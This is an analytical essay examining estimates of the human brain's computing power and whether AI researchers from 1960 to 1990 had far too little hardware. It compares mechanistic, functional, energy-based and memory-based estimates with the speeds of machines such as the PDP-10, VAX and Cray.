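The new rule makes the strong assumption that large neurons do much more useful work than small ones. Moravec's 1998 figures give 10 instructions per second per retinal neuron and 1,000 per brain neuron, so the average brain neuron has to do a hundred times as much useful work. In an exchange with Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith summarises, Moravec argued that evolution can shrink neurons while keeping the total use of energy and materials the same, so a large neuron presumably does enough to justify its size. Sandberg answered that the two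 tissues differ in structure and face different constraints, and preferred to count neurons.

Neither scaling by neuron count nor scaling by volume is clearly right. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its volume, so it dominates an estimate scaled by neuron count and hardly affects one scaled by volume. According to some disputed reports, a few people born without a cerebellum have nearly normal intelligence, which counts somewhat against scaling by neuron count, though others born without one have severe impairments.

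Moravec conceded that 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Like Bostrom's lower figure, his estimate assumes very efficient programs that each replace about a thousand neurons. Bostrom pointed out that nobody yet knew enough about the cortex to write such programs. Moravec's estimate therefore describes the hardware that would be enough for someone who understood the whole brain about as well as researchers understand the retina. AI researchers in the 1970s lacked that understanding as well as fast enough computers.

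### The Deep Blue check

Moravec used chess to test the retina estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second with the help of 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used an average of about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS, to keep up with Deep Blue. This is about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as its full computing power would allow, and concluded that the closeness of the contest supported the estimate.

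But Moravec calculated that efficiency by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate of the brain's computing power that he wanted to test, and nobody measured it. With his earlier estimate of 10^13, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about a third, and with Bostrom's 10^17, about one in 30,000. Either could seem plausible, since nobody knows how much of a grandmaster's brain is used to choose a move.

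The same paper shows how widely such efficiencies can vary. It rates human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. If the brain can perform 10^14 instructions per second, its efficiency at arithmetic is below one in 10^14. Chess suits people better than long multiplication, but their efficiency at chess could still fall within an enormous range.

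The check provides some evidence against a very low estimate. If N were far below 3 × 10^12, Kasparov's play would have required more computation than his brain could perform. But this argument holds only if no program could play as well as Deep Blue with much less computation. Kasparov did not examine 200 million positions a second, so there was clearly another way to play at that level.

### Network models of the retina

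Moravec's 10^9 covers the retina's detection of edges and motion but not its other work. The retina can also compensate for its own delay when an object moves, and it can signal when an expected flash is missing from a regular series. It adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and it helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

An estimate can include everything that ganglion cells encode if it is based on an artificial network trained to predict their spikes. Carlsmith calculates how much computation two such models need. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions reached a correlation above 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. In 2017 Batty and colleagues used a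 recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, on primate cells. It captured about 80 per cent of the variation that a model could explain.

The salamander network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, and the primate network about 10^8. Moravec's figure is 1,000 instructions per second per cell. At the networks' rates, a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 or 100,000 times Moravec's estimate.

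The table shows how Carlsmith scales each retina figure up to the brain. The first column of results is in calculations per second and the other two are in FLOP/s.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From edge and motion detection (10^9) | From the salamander network (10^13) | From the primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
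| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Estimates based on the networks therefore range from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, mostly above Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17. He treats this as weak evidence for a higher N. One reason the evidence is weak is that the computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. The salamander network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Adding cells enlarges only its last layer, so predicting 2,500 cells takes hardly more computation in total and about 2,000 times less per cell. Nobody knows how much sharing a model of a whole retina would allow.

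Two objections to Beniaguev's model of a cortical neuron also apply to the retina models. A smaller network might do as well, and the rest of the brain may not need such exact predictions. A comparison with computer vision suggests that the retina models use more computation than they need. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the objects in photographs, processes ten colour images per second, each 224 by 224 pixels, with half as much computation. Such networks detect edges and then do much further processing that no retina does.

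The models could also be too small, because they were trained on a narrow range of images and leave out adaptation to light and the way neighbouring cells fire together. One expert expected adaptation to add little computation.

It is also unclear whether the retina is typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, its cells have fewer connections, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. The cortex may therefore need more computation for its size than the retina does. Moravec expected the opposite, arguing that because vision is so important to survival, evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average nerve tissue. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, saw nothing especially simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell.

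### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's other functional estimate starts from image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Recognising objects is a better test of the brain than chess or arithmetic, because natural selection favoured animals that were good at spotting food and predators. Classifiers are also about as accurate as people on the standard test. EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its five best guesses for about 95 per cent of images, and one human annotator did so for 94.9 per cent.

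The early layers of image classifiers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first area of cortex to process visual signals. Networks trained only to classify images can predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey neurons, both in V1 and in an area that handles a late stage of object recognition.

However, explainable variation is only a small part of the variation in V1's activity. In the monkey recordings, the image accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in only about half of the neurons, and in those it accounted for about 28 per cent on average. Explaining half of that 28 per cent would therefore explain only about 7 per cent of the variation across all the neurons. Some of the rest has little to do with the image. In mice, V1 activity also varies with the animal's movements and its sense of where it is in a maze.

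To turn a classifier into a brain estimate, Carlsmith needs two further numbers: the share of the brain that does the same job, and the factor by which the classifier would have to grow to match people fully. The estimate is then

N = classifier's FLOP/s × growth factor / share of the brain

EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, about the fastest rate at which people can recognise images. In the middle case, classification takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. The network's computation is multiplied by 100, roughly the increase needed to cope better with photographs unlike those in its training set. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Less and more demanding assumptions give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

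Both numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the largest growth factor, 1,000. He also doubts that the share of the brain has a definite value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The choice of task matters as well, because a network that also locates every object in an image can use 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

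This method would give an estimate far above 10^17 FLOP/s only if EfficientNet-B2 used about a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1 per cent of V1. That is possible, but Carlsmith still takes the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

### Hearing, speech and translation

Others have applied the method to sound and language. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil used Lloyd Watts's simulation of the parts of the brain that process sound. The simulation needed about 10^11 calculations per second to work out where sounds come from. Kurzweil treated this as the work of 0.1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, the same as Moravec's figure.

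In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that people use more than 0.1 per cent of the brain for this. Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second, and Drexler compared it with 1 per cent of the brain. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

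| Task | Program's cost per second | Growth factor | Assumed share of the brain | Estimate for the brain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, low case | 10^10 FLOP | 10 | 0.1 to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP |
| Classifying images, middle case | 10^10 FLOP | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP |
| Classifying images, high case | 10^10 FLOP | 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP |
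| Locating sounds | 10^11 calculations | none | 0.1% | 10^14 calculations |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 FLOP | none | more than 0.1% | at most 10^12 FLOP |
| Translating text | 10^11 FLOP | none | 1% | 10^13 FLOP |

Drexler's estimates are lower than Carlsmith's partly because they include no growth factor. A person listening to speech also follows the meaning and notices the speaker's mood, so transcription alone may take less than 0.1 per cent of the brain. But if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s and transcription takes 10^9 FLOP/s, transcription would use only one part in 10^8 of the brain, or about a thousand neurons. It is hard to believe that so few neurons could do it. More likely, the brain does less than 10^17 FLOP/s, or the program needs far less computation than neurons do for the same task.

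Even the lowest functional estimates, at about 10^12, are a million times what a 1-MIPS computer could do. But the computing requirements of the programs themselves are firmer evidence than the scaled-up totals. A speech recogniser that needs 10^9 FLOP/s would take almost 17 minutes to process one second of speech on a machine running at a million FLOP/s. Sphinx II, a more modest recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, needed less. Moravec describes it as handling any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry, over a hundred times the power of a 1-MIPS machine.

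## Whether the estimates show the least computing needed

An estimate of N gives an amount of computing that would be enough for human-level performance. The argument about early AI depends instead on the minimum amount needed. Even an accurate estimate of N therefore does not establish Bostrom's second premise, that a machine needs roughly N.

Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required. He gives the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and has only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better engineer could manage with far fewer.

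AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) also allows that machines might match people before human-level hardware exists, because better software could make up for weaker hardware. It defines human-level hardware as machines that do as many computations as a brain at no greater cost.

### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

People often blur this distinction by asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith thinks the question has no single answer, just as no particular number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge until someone says what the bricks have to do. He separates four things that people might mean:

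- **Any method:** the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks in any way at all. The running claim is about this number, but it depends on how efficient a program can be in theory, and brains give only indirect evidence about that.
- **A brain-like method:** the FLOP/s needed to do the tasks roughly as the brain does them. It is hard to say how close the likeness must be. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does, and resemble a brain in no other way.
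- **A method people can find:** the FLOP/s needed by a program that some realistic process of training or engineering would produce. This is close to the development claim.
- **A computer's rating:** the number of operations the brain performs per second. The answer depends on what counts as an operation, since ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses.

A sensible definition should also work for computers. For a V100 graphics processor, it should give the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip performs. One definition that meets this requirement is the smallest number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task a perfectly skilled programmer could make the device do. But nobody has settled what it would mean to program a brain.

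Mechanistic estimates fit the brain-like meaning best, while functional estimates are more informative about programs that people can find. Neither directly measures what the running claim requires.

### The physical limit

Carlsmith also considers two ways of estimating N that do not involve modelling neurons or copying what they do. One starts from the brain's energy supply. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets the least energy that a device must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

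energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the result is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Some of the energy goes on maintenance rather than signalling, perhaps 40 per cent, but that hardly changes a limit this rough.

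Converting erased bits into FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits unless the machine saves an input. Circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps.

| Assumption | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP erases one bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Each FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases 8 bits | 9 × 10^20 |
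| Each FLOP erases 512 bits, as in an efficient digital circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers | 10^19 |

These would be firm upper limits if the brain computed with FLOPs, but it may not. In theory, a machine can do any calculation while erasing hardly any bits. For example, it can make a multiplication reversible by keeping one of the inputs. Finding the two prime factors of a number need not erase anything either, because the factors and the number determine each other. Yet a computer needs many FLOPs to find them. If the brain did useful calculations while erasing few bits, matching it could take many FLOPs per bit erased.

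Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith doubted that the brain computes without erasing bits. Avoiding erasure saves energy only in a machine whose parts waste almost none, and the brain's parts are large, warm and noisy. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than 10 billion times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. Christiano was also very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, to do computation equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 such molecules per second, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. These arguments are persuasive, but they depend on how much energy neurons waste and rely very little on Landauer's principle.

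The energy limit is evidence against very high estimates of N. It makes the 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s estimated for detailed brain emulation implausible as requirements for matching what people can do. Carlsmith puts the whole-brain figure scaled up from Beniaguev's model of a neuron at about 10^21 FLOP/s, which is below the highest ceiling, roughly equal to the second and a hundred times the third. The limit cannot support the second premise, though, because an upper bound on the brain's computing does not rule out a program that needs much less.

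### The communication estimate

The other method is based on the information that moves around the brain. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and counts each spike crossing a synapse as traversing one edge, or link, in a network. The corresponding computer benchmark measures how fast a machine carries out a search that spreads link by link through a large random network.

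To convert the result into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers. They traversed 1 to 2 billion edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 billion, or about 530 FLOPs per edge. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have that ratio, and its range does not include uncertainty about the method. The estimate is also not fully independent of the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, because both start from synapses times firing rate. The conversion amounts to allowing 530 FLOPs per spike instead of 1 to 100. The 530 reflects how engineers balanced computation and communication in eight supercomputers, and that balance changes. Traditional processors did less computation per unit of communication than recent ones.

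Christiano tried a similar comparison with a V100. The chip moves about 10^12 bytes per second internally, compared with a rough guess of 10^11 between nearby neurons. Its links to other chips carry 3 × 10^11 bytes per second, compared with perhaps 10^9 over long distances in the brain. If the brain's ratio of computing to communication is the same as the V100's, it does 10^14 FLOP/s or less. But the brain exceeds the V100 when compared by memory, because storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these numbers.

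The communication method does give a minimum for simulating a brain with all its connections and spikes. The computer would have to traverse at least as many edges per second as the brain does. This minimum does not apply to a program that works in some other way.

### The minimum set by the senses

A true minimum has to come from the task rather than from the brain. Moravec's figures for the retina, a million points and ten images a second, make 10^7 points per second. A 1-MIPS computer executes 10^6 instructions per second, which leaves a tenth of an instruction for each point. Even a perfect program has to read its input, so a machine that looks at everything in view needs around 10 MIPS before it does any work on what it sees. (It may need somewhat less if several points fit into one instruction.)

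This bound holds for any method, but it is only ten times what a 1-MIPS machine can do. Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina assumes that each detection takes 100 instructions, as it does in existing vision programs, and a better program might need fewer.

A machine might not have to look at everything in detail. Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that the impression of a scene detailed throughout is an illusion. A robot could likewise examine only a patch of 100 by 100 points closely. At ten images a second, a 1-MIPS machine would then have ten instructions per point, still only a tenth of what Moravec's edge and motion detection takes.

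Many tasks involve no images. An advanced typist produces about ten characters a second, so a 1-MIPS machine reading at that speed can run 100,000 instructions for each character. The sensory argument does not show that this is too few for a typed conversation. Researchers can now use small language models to test directly whether it is.

### Reasoning without a deadline

Seeing and moving have deadlines. A robot that takes an hour to notice a ball cannot catch it. Reasoning tasks such as proving a theorem have no such deadline, so in principle no computer with enough memory is too slow to do them, given enough time. A program running on a machine 10^8 times too slow would take about three years for each second of human thought, but its answer would be just as correct.

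At three years of machine time per second of human thought, a problem that takes a person ten minutes would take the machine about 1,900 years. Nobody would wait that long, but a researcher might well wait a week. In a week, a 1-MIPS machine executes 6 × 10^11 instructions, or 10^9 for each second of the person's ten minutes. For a problem of this length, the running claim therefore requires that no program can reason as well as a person on 10^9 operations per second. Even the lowest brain estimates based on working programs are about a thousand times higher. A program that needed only 10^9 would have to be far more efficient than those estimates suggest, but none of them shows that such a program is impossible.

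Waiting a week for each answer would hinder the search for the program more than it would hinder running the finished program. A researcher would get about 50 runs a year, and most runs of an unfinished program reveal only mistakes. The lack of a deadline therefore weakens the running claim much more than the development claim.

### How much a person remembers

Running a program for longer does not make up for too little memory. If a program needs a billion independent bits of fact, it has to store a billion bits somewhere, however clever its design. A memory estimate could therefore set a true minimum, but only if it measures what people know rather than what their synapses could hold. Moravec's estimate of 100 million megabytes, which allows one byte per synapse, measures what synapses could hold.

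In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people know. He used measured rates at which people take in and lose long-term memories, and the amount of information they need for tasks that rely on memory. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which the mathematician Alan Turing had thought ample for a machine to pass as human in typed conversation. By that measure, the memory of a one-megabyte computer of 1980 fell short by a factor of about 100 rather than 100 million. Disks and tapes could hold more, but access was slower.

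Zheng and Meister reach a higher figure by assuming the most a person could learn. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The total of about 5 gigabytes is 5,000 times the memory of the 1980 computer, but only a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes they calculate for the synapses.

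One objection is that people may absorb much more information without noticing. One reply uses the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range of angles perfectly, the change amounts to about two bits, because the same statistics hold everywhere in the visual field. The example is less convincing for skills such as balance, which involve more than the statistics of a scene.

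Thomas Landauer speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because the brain can hold far more than it has to store. If so, a program limited to 125 megabytes might hold everything a person knows and still be worse than a person at finding the right fact. A program for one narrow task, though, needs only a fraction of an adult's knowledge, so the memory minimum applies to general human ability rather than to everything early researchers attempted.

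### Whether evolution made the brain efficient

If the brain were close to the most efficient machine possible for its work, the amount of computing that is enough to do that work would also be close to the least amount necessary. There is some reason to think it might be, because brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same weight of muscle, by one estimate that Carlsmith cites. Moravec therefore objects that natural selection should have removed any spare neurons.

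Zheng and Meister find little sign of spare neurons. In the primate retina, one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of the field, so no duplicate circuit takes over. They also think neurons are less noisy than commonly believed. In one experiment, a single neuron in a monkey's cortex distinguished two images as precisely as the whole monkey did. This evidence counts against Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes that the brain is highly redundant.

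A brain can keep every neuron busy and still use an inefficient method. Evolution had to build with cells and could only modify what already existed, so it may never have reached methods that suit a digital computer. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a huge number of spikes, but a computer can do it in one FLOP. The brain's methods are more likely to be efficient for seeing and moving, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve.

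Christiano made a more careful version of the argument. He expected that the brain does at least some of the things people can do in nearly the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If it is true, a machine that matches people at everything needs roughly N, and Bostrom's second premise holds for that very demanding standard. But a machine might still need less than N to prove theorems or hold a conversation.

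### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour seems to carry remarkably little information. Zheng and Meister calculate the rate for a typist as

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

A character of English carries only about one bit because the text before it makes it easy to guess. Other activities give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorises one of about 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second. The listed rates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The senses gather about 10^9 bits per second, about a hundred million times as much.

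The rate includes only choices that matter to the task. In an example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a typist's choice of key counts as information, but variations in how the typist presses it do not.

A 1-MIPS machine can execute 100,000 instructions for every bit a person produces, but this doesn't show that thinking takes little computing. The amount of information in an answer is a poor guide to the work of finding it. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, but Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to pick its moves well. Whether a mathematical statement is true is a single bit, and settling it can take centuries. The figure of 10 bits per second shows that early computers could easily deliver answers at human speed, but not how much computing they needed to find them.

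Zheng and Meister offer more direct evidence that some thinking takes little computing. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce much of monkeys' behavior when they make simple decisions about what they see. Izhikevich's neuron model takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, so the circuit's neurons would need about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s. That is about 30 times what a 1-MIPS machine could do even at one instruction per FLOP. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which handles goals and plans, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

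They do not conclude that most of those neurons are unnecessary. Everyday life consists of thousands of brief tasks, each with its own goal and its own use of the senses. Making tea alone takes about 45 of them. The brain may need its billions of neurons to switch between these tasks and send the right information to each. If so, a model of one simple decision leaves out the work that requires most of the neurons.

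The figure is disputed. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei calls the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

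If the objection is right, much of N may go to seeing and moving, and deliberate reasoning could need far less. The machines of the 1970s would still have been far too slow for a robot with human senses and reflexes, but estimates of the whole brain cannot show how far they fell short of what a program that only reasons would need.

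## The computers AI researchers used from 1960 to 1990

Bostrom's claim that early AI researchers had only a tiny fraction of N is the easiest of his premises to check, because manufacturers published the speeds and prices of their machines and programmers ran the same test programs on many of them.

Moravec made the more specific claim that AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years, and he attributed this to funding. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. As the price of each machine fell, the number of machines grew, so the gains in efficiency went into having more machines rather than more powerful ones.

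A machine's speed is its price multiplied by the speed each dollar buys. In Moravec's account, the price of the machines used for AI fell by a factor of 1,000 between 1965 and 1988. He also says that computing power per dollar doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that, or by a factor of about 7,000 over the same period. On his figures, the fall in price offset most of this gain, but AI machines should still have become about seven times faster.

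### What the machines could do

The table lists the main machines. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1977) gives the MIPS figures for the PDP-6 and PDP-10. Bell, Kotok and their colleagues worked for Digital Equipment Corporation, which built both machines. The relative speeds come from McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which rates each machine against the VAX-11/780.

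| Machine | Year | MIPS | Speed relative to VAX-11/780 | Most memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.15 MB | $1.7 million |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | 0.25 | not rated | 1.2 MB | $120,000 for the processor, $2 million fully equipped |
| PDP-10, KA10 processor | 1967 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.4 MB at MIT | $300,000 to $700,000 |
| PDP-10, KL10 processor | 1975 | 1.8 | 1.47 | 19 MB | $600,000 to $1.2 million |
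| VAX-11/780 | 1978 | 1 | 1 | 8 MB | $500,000 |
| Symbolics 3600 | 1983 | 4 to 5.5 (simple Lisp instructions) | not rated | over 30 MB | $49,900 to $65,900 for later models |
| Sun-3 | 1985 | about 1 for a typical model | not rated | 4 MB or more | about $10,000 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | not comparable | 86 | 8 MB | $8 million |

Moravec's flat line starts too high. The IBM 704, which several AI centres used in the late 1950s, took 24 microseconds to add two numbers, so it could do only about 42,000 additions a second. Moravec credited it with "a good fraction of a MIPS". McCallum's overall rating is even lower than the addition speed suggests, at 1/160 of a VAX. The first AI programs therefore ran on computers that were at least 24 times slower than a 1 MIPS machine.

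The PDP-6 and PDP-10 suited AI work unusually well. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were among the users who advised on the PDP-6, and its designers wanted it to run Lisp efficiently. Memory was a severe limit at first. According to Computer History Wiki's *ITS machine configurations*, the AI laboratory at MIT began with 16,384 words of 36 bits each, about 74 kilobytes. A memory sixteen times as large arrived in the summer of 1966 but took another year to work fully. Laboratories bought so little memory because it was expensive. Digital Equipment Corporation's *PDP 6 Price List* (1965) gives a price of $126,000 for 16,384 words of the faster memory, slightly more than the processor.

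For most of the 1970s AI researchers used PDP-10s, which Moravec put at just under 1 MIPS. That figure is too high for the KA10, the machine his own laboratory had when he wrote the 1976 essay. Bell and colleagues give it 0.38 MIPS, and the Computer History Wiki says an instruction took about three microseconds, or roughly 0.33 MIPS. The KL10 was four to five times faster than the KA10. Between 1964 and 1975 the Digital machines sped up about sevenfold, while the price of a processor roughly doubled, in line with inflation. Digital's designers had always used better technology to make this family faster and never considered selling the same speed for less, although they thought that in 1975 they could have built a processor equal to the PDP-6 to sell for $10,000.

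Dozens of people might share a PDP-10, and Moravec estimated in 1978 that this left each of them about a tenth of its power. By that estimate, a user of the KA10 had about 0.04 MIPS, no more than the IBM 704 provided. Each program could address only 262,144 words, or 1.2 megabytes, even if the laboratory had installed more memory.

### The early 1980s

Around 1980 many groups bought Digital's VAX computers. Moravec says they cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS, but McCallum lists the VAX-11/780 at $500,000. Moravec was probably thinking of smaller models such as the VAX-11/750, which was slower. *The Implementation and Optimization of Portable Standard LISP for the Cray* (Anderson, Kessler and Galway, 1986) reports that a standard algebra test took 60 seconds on the 780 and 90 seconds on the 750.

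Lisp machines were single-user computers with circuits designed to run Lisp. The project that led to them began at MIT in 1974, and Symbolics, a company that grew out of it, sold the best-known models. Symbolics (1985) says its 3600 family ran most simple Lisp instructions in one machine cycle of 180 to 250 nanoseconds, or 4 to 5.5 million a second. The hardware checked data types at the same time, which an ordinary computer needs extra instructions to do. A program could address a gigabyte of memory, nearly a thousand times the PDP-10's limit, though most of that gigabyte was on disk. By the autumn of 1985, Symbolics had installed more than 1,500 systems.

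Lisp programmers compared machines with a small program called TAK, which does little except call itself. It took 0.60 seconds on a Symbolics 3600, 0.48 seconds on a KL10, and between 0.83 and 3.1 seconds on a VAX-11/780, depending on the version of Lisp. By this measure, one researcher with a Lisp machine had roughly the speed of the KL10 that a whole laboratory had shared in the late 1970s. Little more can be concluded from TAK. *Lisp Evaluation and Timing* (Masinter and Gabriel, 1982) warned that such tests are nearly useless unless one understands what each one measures.

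Ordinary workstations soon caught up with Lisp machines. GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a table from the end of 1987, shows a Sun 3/260 running five small tests 1.7 to 8.5 times as fast as the basic 3600. This helps to explain why the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Moravec's figure of about 1 MIPS for a Sun-3 therefore fits only the cheaper models. Stanford KSL's *KSL Brochure* reports that by about 1989 one group at Stanford had 36 Lisp machines and 80 Apple Macintoshes, and used the Macintoshes for much of its routine work.

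The claim that AI stood still at 1 MIPS is therefore roughly right for laboratory machines between 1967 and the mid-1980s, most of which ran at 0.4 to 2 MIPS. It is wrong for the 1950s, when machines were much slower, and somewhat wrong for the late 1980s, when the better workstations ran at several MIPS. Even between 1967 and the mid-1980s, it is wrong for individual researchers, because moving from a shared PDP-10 to a private workstation gave each of them at least ten times as much computing power.

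The computers AI researchers used still fell far behind the fastest ones on sale. The fastest machines improved about 1,300-fold between the IBM 7090 of 1959 and the Cray-1, by McCallum's ratings. Ordinary processors improved too, by about 25 per cent a year before the mid-1980s, according to a chart by the computer architect John Hennessy. At that rate, a good processor of 1986 would be about six times as fast as a VAX of 1978.

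### What a supercomputer would have added

In March 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open running on a Control Data Cyber 176, which Moravec described as about 20 times as fast as the computers previously used for chess. Most laboratories never had access to such a fast machine, so Hanson's question about the largest machine an AI researcher could use should be answered with numbers.

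The Cray-1 cost 16 times as much as a VAX-11/780 and was 86 times as fast on McCallum's rating. Its successor, the Cray X-MP of 1982, had two processors and a peak speed of about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Supercomputers reached their peak speeds only on long, regular calculations with rows of numbers. On Linpack, a standard test of solving linear equations, the Cray-1 ran at 1.2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of its peak of 1.6 × 10^8.

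AI programs suited these machines even less. Anderson and colleagues adapted a version of Lisp for the Cray at Los Alamos and compared its speed with that of the same Lisp on other computers. Across six test programs, the Cray was only 7 to 20 times as fast as a VAX-11/780. On the algebra test, it took 3 seconds and the VAX took 60. An IBM 3081, an ordinary business mainframe, came within a factor of about two of the Cray's speed. Lisp spends much of its time following links between places in memory, and the Cray took 14 times as long to fetch an item from memory as from its internal registers, compared with about four times as long on more conventional computers. The programmers had not finished tuning the system, and their changes so far had cut running times by 12 to 29 per cent. Even so, an AI laboratory running Lisp would have got about as much speed per dollar from VAXes as from a Cray.

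### The size of the shortfall

The table shows four estimates of N, the brain's computing power, divided separately by the speed of a 1-MIPS machine and by two speeds for a supercomputer. Three of the estimates are the low end, middle and high end of Carlsmith's range, and the fourth is Moravec's 10^14. The supercomputer speeds are the peak of the 1982 Cray X-MP and 20 MIPS, which is the best Lisp result on a Cray if a VAX counts as 1 MIPS.

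| Brain estimate, operations per second | 1-MIPS machine | Cray X-MP at its peak | Cray running Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 million times too slow | 25,000 times | 500,000 times |
| 10^14 | 100 million times | 250,000 times | 5 million times |
| 10^15 | 1 billion times | 2.5 million times | 50 million times |
| 10^17 | 100 billion times | 250 million times | 5 billion times |

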